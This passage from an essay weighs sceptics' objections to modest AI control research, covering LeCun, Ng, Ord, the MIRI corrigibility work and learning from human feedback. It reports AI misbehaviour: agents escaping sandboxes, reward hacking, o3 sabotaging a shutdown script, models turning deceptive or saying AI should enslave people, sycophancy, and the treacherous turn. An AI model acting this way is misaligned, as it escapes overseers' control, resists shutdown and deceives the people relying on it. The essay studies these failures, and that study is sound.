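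These comparisons are compatible with control research. Cars have brakes and jets rarely crash because many people worked on brakes and jets, often after accidents. Anyone who says AI will be safe because engineers will make it safe is predicting that somebody will do the research. However, the engineering view does count against a separate field of worried specialists, since it implies that the people who build the systems should do the safety work as they go.

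LeCun has his own proposal for doing so, which he calls objective-driven AI. Ordinary language models produce their answers one word at a time, and LeCun agrees with many people worried about AI risk that such systems are hard to control. An objective-driven system would instead use a model of the world to predict the outcome of a possible sequence of actions. One objective would measure how well that outcome achieves the task, while others, the guardrails, would measure whether it crosses some limit. The system would search for the sequence with the best total score before acting. A household robot, for instance, could have a guardrail against moving a knife quickly when a person is near.

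This is control research by any reasonable definition, although LeCun thinks little of the field. It also faces the problem of the cleaning robot and the vase. A guardrail protects only what its designer thought to include, and only if the robot's model of the world predicts the danger correctly. Designers could make a lot of progress by adding guardrails as robots break things in tests. Whether that is enough depends on how bad the first uncorrected mistake can be, so LeCun's confidence rests on his belief that AI improves gradually and in many places at once. He told the Seoul panel that this is why no superhuman AI could suddenly appear and take over.

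Etzioni, another sceptic who signed the 2015 open letter, tied his support to visible progress. In a 2020 essay for MIT Technology Review, he listed achievements that would serve as canaries in a coal mine, such as self-driving cars that could cope with ordinary roads. He thought that once these achievements began to appear, people would still have ample time to design off switches and decide on limits that AI must not cross. Until then, he thought Ng's comparison with Mars was right. Driverless taxis now carry paying passengers in several American cities, which comes close to one of his signs. Someone who accepted his reasoning in 2020 would therefore find it hard to say today that the work should wait.

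LeCun thinks the break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 supports the engineering view. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. OpenAI had meant to run the agents in sandboxes, or sealed-off computing environments, but LeCun said the sandboxes were "leaky and horribly designed". He called such incidents "totally preventable" and said many AI laboratories don't understand cybersecurity.

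LeCun may well be right about the sandboxes, and an OpenAI safety researcher made a similar complaint about security that week. But a system that does exactly what its instructions say, in a way nobody wanted, also fits what Amodei and colleagues called reward hacking in 2016. Both diagnoses support more work on containment and on specifying tasks. The two sides disagree about what the incident suggests for future systems. LeCun sees careless management, which companies can correct. People worried about AI risk are concerned that developers at one of the richest AI companies were this careless with systems much weaker than the ones they plan to build.

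### Critics of present harms

The debate has always had more than two sides. McQue (2026), in *The AI safety debate is confusing*, a guide for the American broadcaster NPR, describes it as a contest among many voices and ideologies. Some of the firmest opponents of work on extinction risk are researchers who think AI is already dangerous.

The best known are Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who together led Google's team on AI ethics, and Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington. They co-wrote a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, which led to a dispute with Google that ended with Gebru and Mitchell leaving the company. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Gebru, Mitchell, Bender and their co-author Angelina McMillan-Major replied that AI's harms were already here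 and came from what people and companies did. They named the exploitation of workers, the taking of data, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that regulators should concentrate on those harms by demanding transparency and holding companies to account.

In a 2023 post that OODA Loop reproduced, Bender also objected to journalists' descriptions of a "schism" between AI safety and AI ethics as ahistorical. She contrasted people who study actual harms with others who make noise about fears "inspired by fantasies" of all-powerful machines. In *The A.I. Wars Have Three Factions, and They All Crave Power* (2023), the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called hype about hypothetical existential risks "a misguided bet with our future". They borrowed the historian David Brock's term for such fears, "wishful worries",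 meaning problems that would be nice to have compared with the real agonies of the present.

Part of this is a claim that p is practically zero, and the arithmetic above applies to it. The other part is about cost, and here the critics have found a real gap in the small-chance argument. The research has to be worth more than the best other use of the $10 million, not just more than $10 million. Suppose, to continue the invented example, that spending the same money on detecting discrimination in lending software would do $50 million worth of good. The control programme then has to beat $50 million, so the threshold rises from 0.01% to 0.05%. A sceptic who puts p at 0.1% still supports the programme, but one who puts it at 0.03% no longer does. The same comparison applies to things that money can't easily buy, such as the time legislators and journalists have for AI.

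Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested whether reading about existential risk diverts people's attention from AI's present harms. In three online experiments with more than 10,000 people, published in 2025, it made participants more concerned about catastrophes but no less concerned about present harms, which worried them more than catastrophes throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest version of the diversion claim. It doesn't show what happens in a parliament or a foundation, where one item on the agenda does displace another.

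Whether control research takes money away from studies of unfair lending depends on the funder. Donors who support control research because they fear a catastrophe probably wouldn't otherwise have paid for those studies. But the two subjects can compete directly for government research budgets and university posts.

Some control research can serve both purposes. Methods for finding out why a model reached a decision are useful both to someone who fears a scheming machine and to someone whose loan application a model rejected. But Gebru, Bender and Mitchell attribute most of the harm to what companies choose to do with their systems. An AI system that obeys its owner perfectly doesn't solve that problem and may make it worse. They can consistently regard control research as legitimate but a low priority. The modest programme needs only that from them, provided that it stays modest and its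 supporters don't present it as the main thing to do about AI.

### The backlash of September 2026

In 2015 sceptics complained that talk of extinction would scare investors away from AI. Many now say AI companies encourage it because it is good for business.

The charge quickly became prominent. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced that he was resigning from Anthropic in posts that drew more than 173 million views. He wrote that employees at these companies "earnestly believe" AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Amodei then called on companies in an essay to "pace the frontier", or coordinate to slow AI development, and both Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, endorsed the idea. Opponents replied that it was all a scheme, and President Trump posted that fears of AI "taking over the World" were "a HOAX".

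Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, collected more than 10,000 posts from the social network X and sorted them into nine lines of attack. Some posts called the safety movement a "doomer cult" or linked it to the "woke left". Others attacked METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, or argued that existing liability law made regulation unnecessary. All nine had been around for some time, and each rose sharply just after Coxon resigned. Johnston traced much of the activity to overlapping accounts with links to the White House, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and political groups that the AI industry supports.

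That is evidence of an organised campaign, but it has limits. Johnston looked for accounts promoting the narrative, so the sample can't show what share of all sceptics have ties to industry. Some of the busiest accounts had no known ties, and a few belonged to people on the left who consider the fears industry hype. Johnston also concedes that well-funded groups are working hard on the other side, so funding can't count against only one side's arguments.

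LeCun voices most of the sceptics' suspicions. In May 2026 he told people not to listen to chief executives about AI and jobs, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products sound powerful (Angelo, 2026, *An AI ‘godfather’ says CEOs hyping job loss are ‘extremely destructive’*). He told Forlini that people in AI safety "usually have an agenda to push", by which he meant effective altruism. He pointed out that Dario Amodei's sister Daniela, the president of Anthropic, is married to a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, for years the largest funder of safety research. On 22 November, according to the Chinese news outlet 观察者网, in *图灵奖得主锐评Anthropic掌门人* (2026), he accused Dario Amodei of having exaggerated the dangers for seven years to get open models outlawed and keep control for himself. Open models are models that their developers let anyone download and run.

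Parts of this are fair. In February 2019, when Amodei was a research director at OpenAI, the company held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 as too dangerous to release. Researchers at Cornell University later asked people to rate the credibility of its output on a scale of one to ten. The full version scored 6.91, and a version half the size, which OpenAI had already released, scored 6.72, so holding back the full version can't have protected anyone much.

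But LeCun's accusations aren't very consistent. He calls the warnings "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine", which would make them a strange way to promote a product. In October he called Amodei "completely deluded", which implies that Amodei believes the warnings, but in November he described the same warnings as a calculated bid for control.

Alexander returned to the subject that autumn in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), which argues that the ploy theories are plainly false for three reasons. Experts without ties to the companies are as concerned as experts inside them. The leaders who now give the warnings gave the same ones before they had companies to promote. The supposed schemes would also be very stupid as corporate plots.

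Alexander supports the first reason with a 2024 survey of AI researchers, most of them academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance of human extinction or something about as bad. He also lists people who gave up money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, refused to sign an agreement not to criticise OpenAI when he left in 2024, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. Alexander describes Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, as unaffiliated with any major AI company, but Hinton had worked at Google until he resigned to speak about the danger.

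The second reason is harder to answer. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he had no job in technology, Amodei took part in a long written debate with Yudkowsky and others about how to deal with superintelligence. In 2017, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety and that he hoped to make them cooperate, which is essentially what he proposed in 2026.

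All of this is strong evidence that Amodei is sincere. It doesn't show that Anthropic's proposals are harmless, because a company can honestly fear a danger and also favour the remedy that would hurt its competitors most. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, takes roughly this position from the left. Noah thinks that Trump is a fool to say AI needs no regulation, but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't design the rules.

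None of this has much bearing on whether to do the research, but it does affect who should do it. If every executive who warned about AI was lying, that would remove one source of evidence about p and leave the rest of the calculation unchanged. But a sceptic who distrusts Anthropic has good reason to want control research done at universities and independent institutes, where the companies can't decide what to publish.

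### Opposing regulation without opposing research

Many of those who reject the warnings oppose laws, pauses and official approval but do not oppose research. The clearest example is David Sacks, who was the White House's chief adviser on AI until March 2026 and now chairs the President's council of science advisers. He told CBS that the reaction to AI "is becoming a panic". The title of CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* indicates that he holds the companies responsible for making their products safe.

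Sacks doesn't mind if Anthropic and OpenAI slow down. He told them they can simply agree not to build superintelligence if they don't want to, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*. But he rejected an exemption from competition law, which he said would let them form a cartel, and any approval process that would replace product liability. He doesn't object to all legislation, however. When a bill drafted by Anthropic began to circulate in Congress in October, he wrote that some of its ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", in a post quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He feared that its threshold, based on the computing used to train a model, would eventually cover most start-ups.

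A company that has to pay for the damage its products do has a reason to find out how to control them, so liability can encourage control research. From 9 December 2026, European Union rules treat standalone software as a product under strict liability, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove the maker was careless.

Liability works less well for the very large losses in the small-chance argument, because a company can't lose more than it is worth. If the company in the invented example is worth $1 trillion, its managers will use $1 trillion as the loss in the formula where society would use $100 trillion, and the threshold for the same programme rises from 0.01% to 1%. A company that put the risk at 0.1% would then turn down research whose value to society was ten times its cost. After an extinction, there would also be no one to sue. Sacks's position therefore supports control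 research on ordinary failures better than on extreme ones. Someone who shares his dislike of regulation could still want public or charitable money to fund research on the extreme ones.

Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, also objects mainly to the slowdown. "Run as fast as you can," he said at a San Francisco conference in September 2026 where Amodei was calling for the opposite, according to a Guardian report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). The year before, he had argued that companies that want to develop AI responsibly should do it in the open, not in a dark room while telling everyone it is safe. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone in the race, so he has an interest in its speed. Still, his call for openness sets a condition on how people do the research, and independent researchers who want access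 to models have asked for something similar.

In a 2023 discussion of the proposed six-month pause, *Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*, LeCun called a delay in research and development "a new wave of obscurantism", but he accepted regulation of products that reach the public. Ng also rejected the pause, though he acknowledged that AI does real harm today and might do other harm in the future. Both men's objection to restricting research applies to control research too.

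Technical findings about control are hard to separate in practice from arguments for regulation. Amodei told the Senate in 2023 that a company can monitor how people use a model on its own servers, cut off a user or change what the model will do, but loses all of these powers once it releases the model without controls. This technical observation is also an argument for restricting open models, and LeCun interprets it as one. Sceptics who believe that such findings will always lead to legislation have a reason to be wary of the research, even if they would welcome the knowledge.

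### Today's models as the wrong thing to study

The last ground for refusal concerns the research itself. LeCun thinks that language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. He told the Seoul panel that they depend on what they have absorbed from text and don't understand the physical world well enough to predict what will happen next. He thinks a system that could do this would need a completely new design, which his company, AMI Labs, is trying to build. In 2024, while still at Meta, he wrote that researchers needed at least a hint of how to design a system "smarter than a house cat" before urgently working out how to control systems much smarter than people, as Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) reported.

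If he is right, most current control research has a very low r. Years of work on monitoring language models might be of little use for machines that plan by a different method. Some people worried about AI share the concern for a different reason. They doubt that lessons from weak systems will carry over to a superintelligence of any design. This may be the most damaging objection to the small-chance argument, since it could move the research from the first row of the table to the second.

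The damage may be limited, because some faults come from how developers set goals and occur in systems with very little else in common. Reward hacking appeared in video-game agents years before anyone gave a language model control of a computer. LeCun's planned systems would also pursue objectives written by people, so they could go wrong in the same way.

The other reason is that today's models already do things that call for control. In Seoul, LeCun said that current AI only replays accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. The exception for software is a large one, because AI agents use software to break into other computers, and writing it is a large part of AI research. A system could therefore be strong in software, have no grasp of the physical world, and still be hard to contain.

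The objection does give a sceptic good reason to be selective about which research to support. Someone who expects a new design to replace language models should prefer research on problems that any goal-directed system would have, and should want some of the funding to go to researchers working on alternatives. LeCun expects such a replacement and is building guardrails into it from the start.

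## Whether research can help before the systems exist

LeCun's objection to studying today's models is partly about timing. If a design that nobody has invented yet will replace language models, researchers can't tell which of their results will apply to it. In 2015 sceptics used a broader version of this argument against starting research at all. They said nobody can make an unknown machine safe, so work done before the machine exists is wasted.

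### The argument that it is too early

Ng's comparison with Mars is the best-known form of the objection. He told Splinter that AI might turn evil in hundreds or thousands of years, but that this was too far off for him to know how to work on it productively. He thought human-level AI would need "significantly different algorithms", citing machine translation as evidence. The systems of the day had been trained on nearly all the parallel English and Chinese text in the world, yet they translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it.

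So Ng's point depends as much on our ignorance of what future systems will be like as on how far off they are, because a safety measure has to fit a particular machine. Some of Alexander's readers made the same point in 2015 by imagining Turing trying to prevent hacking in 1945. He might have told people to lock their punch cards in a box where German spies couldn't read them. Hanson, quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, wrote that "there was little folks could do in the year 1500" to work out how to control the weapons and organisations of the twentieth century.

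According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview, Hanson also thinks that people will know more about the problem later and that resources spent now won't be available then, so anyone who wants to spend a lot now needs a compelling reason. This version of the objection is strong because it doesn't depend on the danger being small. Someone could expect advanced AI to be catastrophic and still think that research in 2015 was a poor way to prevent it.

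Alexander partly accepted this. Soon after his first essay, he broke the case for research into five claims. He was more than 95% confident that AI would reach human level, that it would go far beyond that level, and that humanity's survival would then depend on the AI's goals. He was only about 50% confident that useful research was already possible and that people should start it straight away.

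The best-known advocates of waiting didn't want to stop others from working on the problem, though. At a conference in March 2016, Ng repeated the comparison with Mars and said he didn't object to other people starting committees on the subject, "but I don't want to be on it" (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). Hanson thought it was worth having perhaps a hundred people pay attention to the problem, which is many more than a couple of bright people.

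### What researchers said in 2016

Many AI researchers agreed with Ng about timing. For AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), Grace and four colleagues wrote to 1,634 presenters at major AI conferences, and 352 replied. Some respondents read a summary by Russell of why advanced AI might be dangerous. He argued that when a system optimises a function of *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often push the others to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for.

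The respondents then rated the value of working on this problem "today, compared to other problems in AI".

| Value of working on it at that point | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Far above other problems | 1.4% |
| Above them | 7% |
| About equal | 28% |
| Below them | 41% |
| Far below them | 22% |

So 63% thought this work less valuable than work on other problems, and about 8% thought it more valuable. Yet 70% had said Russell's argument pointed to a problem of at least moderate importance, so a large group must have accepted the problem but doubted the value of working on it then.

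The item is weaker evidence against the modest programme than it looks, because it only measures a comparison. A researcher could rate the problem below speech recognition and still want a few dozen people to study it, and nearly half the respondents to another question wanted society to give safety research more priority. The answers also don't show people's reasons. Someone could have given the work a low rating because it was too early, too hard or too vague.

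The blog post *Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* (2017) suggests that a belief in easier solutions later might explain 30 to 60% of the gap between the risk researchers reported and the priority they gave it. Another possible reason is concern about careers. If a researcher sees a 5% risk of extinction and a 0.01% chance of being able to prevent it, the chance of making the difference is 0.0005%. If working on such an odd subject also carries a 50% chance of losing a job, the work makes sense only for someone who values humanity at least 100,000 times as much as the job. These are conjectures without data, but the second suggests that "less valuable" may have meant less valuable to the person answering.

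The case for waiting also depends on knowing roughly how long there is to wait, and the respondents were not good at estimating this. Their median estimate was that AI would take 35 years to have an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam competition, a hard mathematics contest for undergraduates, but it took less than ten.

### Reasons to start anyway

Toby Ord, who takes the risk very seriously, made one of the most careful cases for delay. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, he described people as nearsighted about time, because more distant threats are harder to make out. A researcher who spends ten years on the safety of self-improving AI may later find that another part of AI mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. Ord thought that specific research done in 2014 could easily have less than a tenth of the value of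 the same research done later.

Some simple arithmetic shows how strong this argument is. Suppose that money spent on research in 25 years would do ten times as much good as money spent now, but would do nothing if dangerous AI arrived first. Let q be the probability that it does. Waiting is then the better choice if

(1 − q) × 10 > 1

which is true whenever q is below 90%. Uncertainty about when AI will arrive is therefore not enough to justify starting early, although people often argue as if it were.

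But the formula assumes that a funder can buy as much research as it needs at the last moment. Ord gave two main reasons to doubt this. The first, which he called serial depth, is that some research has to be done in order, just as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. Doubling the staff therefore doesn't halve the time. Ord was less sure of this than of anything else in the essay, since the examples he knew from business involved delays of a couple of years at most. Alexander was more confident. He pointed out that philosophers had worked on Pascal's Wager for 345 years without finding a general solution, and that researchers at a 1956 conference had given themselves two months to teach computers human language.

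The other reason to start early is that the field needs time to grow. Ord estimated that an hour spent building a movement early on could produce a hundred hours of work later. The number of full-time technical safety researchers doubled between 2022 and 2025. At that rate, starting three years later would leave the field with half as many people at every later date. Money can't fully make up for this. Even in 2015, some people in the field told Alexander that money was no longer their main shortage after Musk's gift. He thought they had a greater shortage of capable people from AI, mathematics, philosophy and neuroscience.

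Ord concluded that people should put most of their early effort into recruiting, training and working out which problems matter, and leave most of the direct research for later. He made an exception for research that would help with that work, by showing whether the risk was credible or making the subject respectable enough for other academics to join. One reader replied that a movement needs something to gather around, and that people who only talk about doing research will attract others who like to talk about it.

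This is a good argument for the modest programme, and a better one than Alexander gave in his original essay. A few researchers can be worth funding even if most of their results prove useless, because they train the people who will do the later work. The argument also supports keeping the programme small at first. In hindsight, its weak point is the schedule. Ord relied on surveys that put human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, and inferred that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He has since argued in *Broad Timelines* that nobody knows when AI will transform the world, and that people should choose a mix of work with that uncertainty in mind.

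### If there is no later

A hard takeoff would leave no time for the later research. Hanson accepts this. In 2017 he argued that a sudden explosion in one project's abilities was the main reason for society to worry about AI risk at that stage. Without one, he expected law, competition and social norms to restrain AI projects much as they restrain companies, and he thought most problems could wait until people understood the systems. He considers such an explosion unlikely. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* calls this "a huge crux", a point on which the rest of the disagreement depends.

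Even a slower takeoff could leave people with too little warning if early systems are misleading. Bostrom described a "treacherous turn", in which an AI behaves well while people can still stop it and changes once they can't. Tests would then give reassuring results until it was too late to stop the AI. Alexander used heroin to illustrate the problem. Rats, like people, are vulnerable to it, but evolution never produced a defence because for hundreds of millions of years no animal was clever enough to make the pure drug.

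This argument also counts against much early research. If tests on weak systems would mislead engineers later, experiments on them could mislead scientists now for the same reason. The argument doesn't affect research that is independent of the details of the machine. Alexander compared such research to physicists' knowledge that the speed of light limits every possible spaceship, although they can't build one that goes even half as fast. He thought future AI would very probably use either learning from rewards or formal methods of decision-making, so researchers could look for problems that affect every system of those kinds.

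Some safety researchers doubted that future systems would closely resemble present ones. Adam Gleave, who now runs the research non-profit FAR.AI, in 2019 gave only a 10 to 20% chance that human-level AI would come from small variations on existing techniques. But he gave a 40 to 50% chance that a researcher at the time could, without too much work, understand a doctoral thesis describing it, which suggests that research done before such systems exist could still be relevant to them.

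### Szilard and Asilomar

History has few cases of scientists preparing for a technology that didn't yet exist, and Leo Szilard's is the closest. He thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933 without knowing which element could sustain one, and he tried beryllium and indium without success. But he already understood what a chain reaction could be used for, so he assigned his patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. After German chemists split uranium in late 1938, he asked physicists abroad not to publish their follow-up work. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and in April 1939 German physicists alerted their government.

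Szilard had more success in America. In 1940 he helped persuade Enrico Fermi to withhold a measurement suggesting that pure graphite would work in a reactor. German physicists tested impure graphite, decided it was unsuitable and turned to heavy water, which was much harder to get. The secrecy may have slowed them down, though historians disagree about how much difference it made.

This gives some support to both sides. Szilard's early technical work failed for the reason Ng gave, since he didn't know what the machine would be made of. His early thinking about the danger was still useful, because it made him ready to act within weeks of the discovery. But he mainly worked to restrict what people published, which goes further than the modest programme. He also drafted the letter from Einstein to President Roosevelt that helped start the American bomb project.

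The other standard example is the February 1975 meeting at Asilomar, California, where about 140 people, mostly biologists, discussed the risks of combining DNA from different organisms. They agreed to match precautions to the danger of each experiment, and one precaution was to use bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist in Alabama, bred such a strain by 1976. His work was technical, cheap and quick, and it let the research continue.

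However, biologists had been joining DNA in this way since 1972, so Curtiss knew what he was trying to contain. The Asilomar meeting also followed a voluntary halt to some experiments, a step the modest programme rules out. The feared epidemics never came, even after regulators relaxed the rules. The precautions may have prevented an accident, or there may have been little to prevent. Asilomar is evidence that scientists can act before any harm is done, but it is weaker evidence that they can act before the technology exists.

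We also can't estimate a success rate from two famous cases. People remember Szilard because the bomb worked, and someone who spent the 1930s preparing for a technology that never arrived would be much harder to find.

### The 2025 dispute over distant risks

The same disagreement reappeared in 2025 between two groups with very different expectations about AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in "AI as Normal Technology" that AI would spread through society over decades, as earlier technologies had. Because they rejected the idea of a fast takeoff, they saw no need to plan further ahead. They compared the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to think about an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers.

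Their opponents were the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and for which Alexander has written. The group expects AI to start rapidly improving itself within two to ten years. But in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, it also argued from the other side's assumptions, asking what people should do about a crisis that might be 25, 50 or even 200 years away. It cited climate change, the American national debt, antibiotic-resistant bacteria and the housing shortage in big cities as problems that people wish an earlier generation had dealt with. The group accepted that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, but thought that basic precautions could still be worth taking.

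The examples show that delay can be harmful, but they don't answer Ng, who said that he didn't know what to do, whereas the people in each example did. An earlier generation could have built nuclear power stations and houses, or prescribed fewer antibiotics, but it lacked the will. A better example would be a problem that researchers made easier by studying it before they knew what form it would take, and the speed of light is closer to that than the national debt is.

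The two groups disagreed less about what to do than their forecasts suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor expected more ways to keep people in control of AI to emerge, such as auditing systems before release and monitoring them in use, and they wanted more funding for research on risks they considered realistic. Both groups supported incident reporting and whistleblower protection. AI Futures Project described the other side as "maybe 75% allies and only 25% opponents". The remaining dispute over research was mainly about whether methods that control today's AI would still work on much more capable systems. The AI Futures writers thought these methods would only give people more time.

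### Learning from human feedback

Some early research is now old enough to judge by its results. The most successful example began in June 2017, when researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Amodei and Legg, published a way to train a system on a goal that nobody could write down. They started from the safety problem that people often can't specify what they want but can recognise it when they see it.

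A person watched two short clips of a simulated robot and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If R(A) and R(B) are the total rewards that the model gives to clips A and B, it puts the probability that a person prefers A at

P(A preferred) = e^R(A) ÷ (e^R(A) + e^R(B))

When the two rewards are equal, the predicted probability that a person prefers A is 50%. When A's reward is one point higher, it is about 73%. Training adjusts the rewards until these probabilities fit the choices people made, and the robot then learns to maximize the predicted reward. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

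The researchers also found that a simulated hand that was supposed to grasp an object had learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding it. The hand had learned to get approval without grasping the object, the kind of reward hacking Amodei and colleagues had described the year before.

OpenAI then applied the method to language. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained with human feedback to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, was trained in much the same way, and nearly every large chatbot company adopted some version of the method.

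In 2017 no language model could hold a useful conversation, yet a method that researchers had tested on simulated robots worked on chatbots five years later. This is a counterexample to the claim that early work is wasted. The method carried over because both the robots and the chatbots ran on neural networks that could learn from rewards, which is roughly the kind of generality Alexander had hoped for. But five years is a short time, and the underlying technology was still the same. A sceptic can also argue that companies would have invented the method anyway once they had chatbots to sell, which was one of Ord's reasons for waiting.

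Its commercial success makes the safety benefit harder to judge, because chatbot sales also helped pay for stronger models. In 2023 Christiano defended the work, arguing that critics had exaggerated how much it sped up AI. Nobody can rerun the period without it, so r in the earlier formula remains unknown even for the field's best-known success.

The fault in the simulated hand has also persisted. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said it had relied too much on short-term feedback. Training on approval works best when people can tell a good answer from one that only looks good, which would be harder with a system far more capable than its judges.

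### MIRI's mathematical programme

MIRI took the opposite approach. Its researchers assumed that they couldn't know the design of a future AI, so they studied idealised agents, as a physicist might study an engine without friction. One problem they studied was how to design an agent that lets people use its off switch. Suppose an agent gets 10 points for finishing its task and none for shutting down. It then has a reason to stop people from pressing the switch. If the designer makes a shutdown worth 20 points, the agent has a reason to press the switch itself.

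An obvious fix is to add 10 points whenever people shut the agent down, so that the two outcomes are worth the same. Then the agent has no reason to interfere with the switch, but it also has no reason to keep the switch working or to put one in any new system it builds. In the 2015 paper "Corrigibility", Nate Soares, Yudkowsky and two colleagues analysed proposals of this kind and found none that met all their requirements.

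MIRI itself grew steadily more pessimistic. In 2017 it started a new, mostly private line of research, which it reported in 2020 had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it moved most of its effort to policy and public communication.

*Why Don't AI Researchers Panic?* described one possible reason for the difficulty while the work was still going on. It contrasted two kinds of AI. The first starts with a pure theory of intelligence and needs its goals written in before it knows anything about people, while the second learns its goals from training examples. MIRI aimed its programme mostly at something like the first kind, and companies went on to build the second, so in that respect the people who said it was too early were right.

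But MIRI also helped to define problems that other researchers later looked for in real systems. In 2025 Palisade Research, a non-profit that tests AI models, reported that OpenAI's o3 model had sometimes sabotaged a script meant to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers had a name for the missing property and ten years of failed solutions to learn from, but still no solution. A sceptic can conclude from this failure that the work came too early to succeed, while MIRI's supporters can say that a problem this hard needed more people, and needed them sooner.

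### How far alignment training carries over

Ng doubted that anyone could prepare for an unknown machine. Developers now face a smaller version of this problem every time they release a model, because people use it in situations that its training didn't cover. The evidence on how well alignment training works in those situations is mixed.

Some of the evidence is encouraging. OpenAI's 2022 model learned to follow instructions from examples that were almost all in English, but it could often follow instructions in other languages and answer questions about computer code, so the training had taught it something more general than the examples.

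Models can generalise just as widely in the wrong direction. In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, and sometimes said that AI should enslave people. It gave harmful answers to about 20% of a set of selected questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a class. The model had apparently learned something about the intention behind the code, which few people would have predicted.

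A study that Anthropic published in November 2025 bears more directly on whether alignment training can repair such damage. The researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and found that it also became willing to deceive people and sabotage safety research. They then trained it with human feedback on ordinary conversations. Afterwards it behaved well in similar conversations but often still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks, so a company that tested it only in chat would have missed the problem.

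This is the best reason to be cautious about the success of human feedback. The method carried over from simulated robots to chatbots, but the good behaviour it produced in chatbots didn't reliably carry over to agents built from the same models. The step from agents to a superintelligence would be much larger. But the researchers also found a simple remedy. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, it still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. They could find this remedy because they had a working system to experiment on, which Hanson and Ng had said researchers should wait for.

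In all these studies, people noticed the fault and could retrain the model or withdraw it. This is good evidence that research can help with systems a few years ahead, as long as mistakes remain correctable. It can't show whether the same methods would work on a system that could hide its faults from everyone testing it or stop people from correcting them.

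## Why the worried are now divided over bans and alarm

Control research has worked best on systems whose mistakes people can still correct. Anyone who expects people to lose that ability soon has a reason to try to delay the loss, and many of the worried now want governments to slow or ban the most advanced AI. Alexander wrote in 2015 that nobody should try to ban AI research, but in late 2026 he called a mutual pause that includes governments his "first-choice solution", in a reply that Pace quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (2026).

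### Why the worried accepted the conditions in 2015

The worried had practical reasons for accepting "no bans, no alarm". Enforcing a ban looked hopeless. *Responses to Catastrophic AGI Risk* (2015), a review by Kaj Sotala and Roman Yampolskiy, found no precedent for humanity permanently giving up a general-purpose technology of this kind. AI research was also easy to hide. The neural network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 was trained on two graphics cards made for video games, and inspectors could not search every home that had such cards.

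A ban in one country could also push research abroad, where it would continue, perhaps with less care. Within a country, the developers most likely to obey a weak ban would be those already worried about safety, so the ban could leave the research to careless developers.

Alarm threatened the relationship that the worried had only just begun to build with AI researchers, who would have to solve the control problem or at least put a solution into practice. Some of these researchers already felt that the press was maligning their field. Alexander was still defending this cooperative approach in August 2022, in the essay *Why Not Slow AI Progress?* He asked readers to imagine a friendly "fossil fuel community" in which oil companies and environmental campaigners went to the same parties. He thought AI was like that, and that safety researchers who turned on the AI companies would lose their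 influence over them.

That December, Katja Grace challenged the consensus in an AI Impacts piece, *Let's think about slowing down AI*. In her experience, people usually answered any proposal to slow AI with "of course not" and then avoided the subject. She also noticed a double standard among people in AI safety, who responded to enormous difficulties in technical alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treated the difficulty of slowing AI as a reason not to try. Grace acknowledged that the community was large and others might have had different experiences.

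These reasons are judgements about tactics, and they don't imply that AI research should go ahead whatever the danger. Two of them had weakened by 2023. The strongest models then needed thousands of specialised chips, which only a few companies make and which fill large buildings, so a government could at least find the biggest projects. ChatGPT had made AI a public subject, and researchers as senior as Hinton and Bengio had joined the worried, so raising the alarm was less likely to turn the whole field against those who did it. The fear that work would move abroad has not weakened in the same way.

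### From a pause to a prohibition

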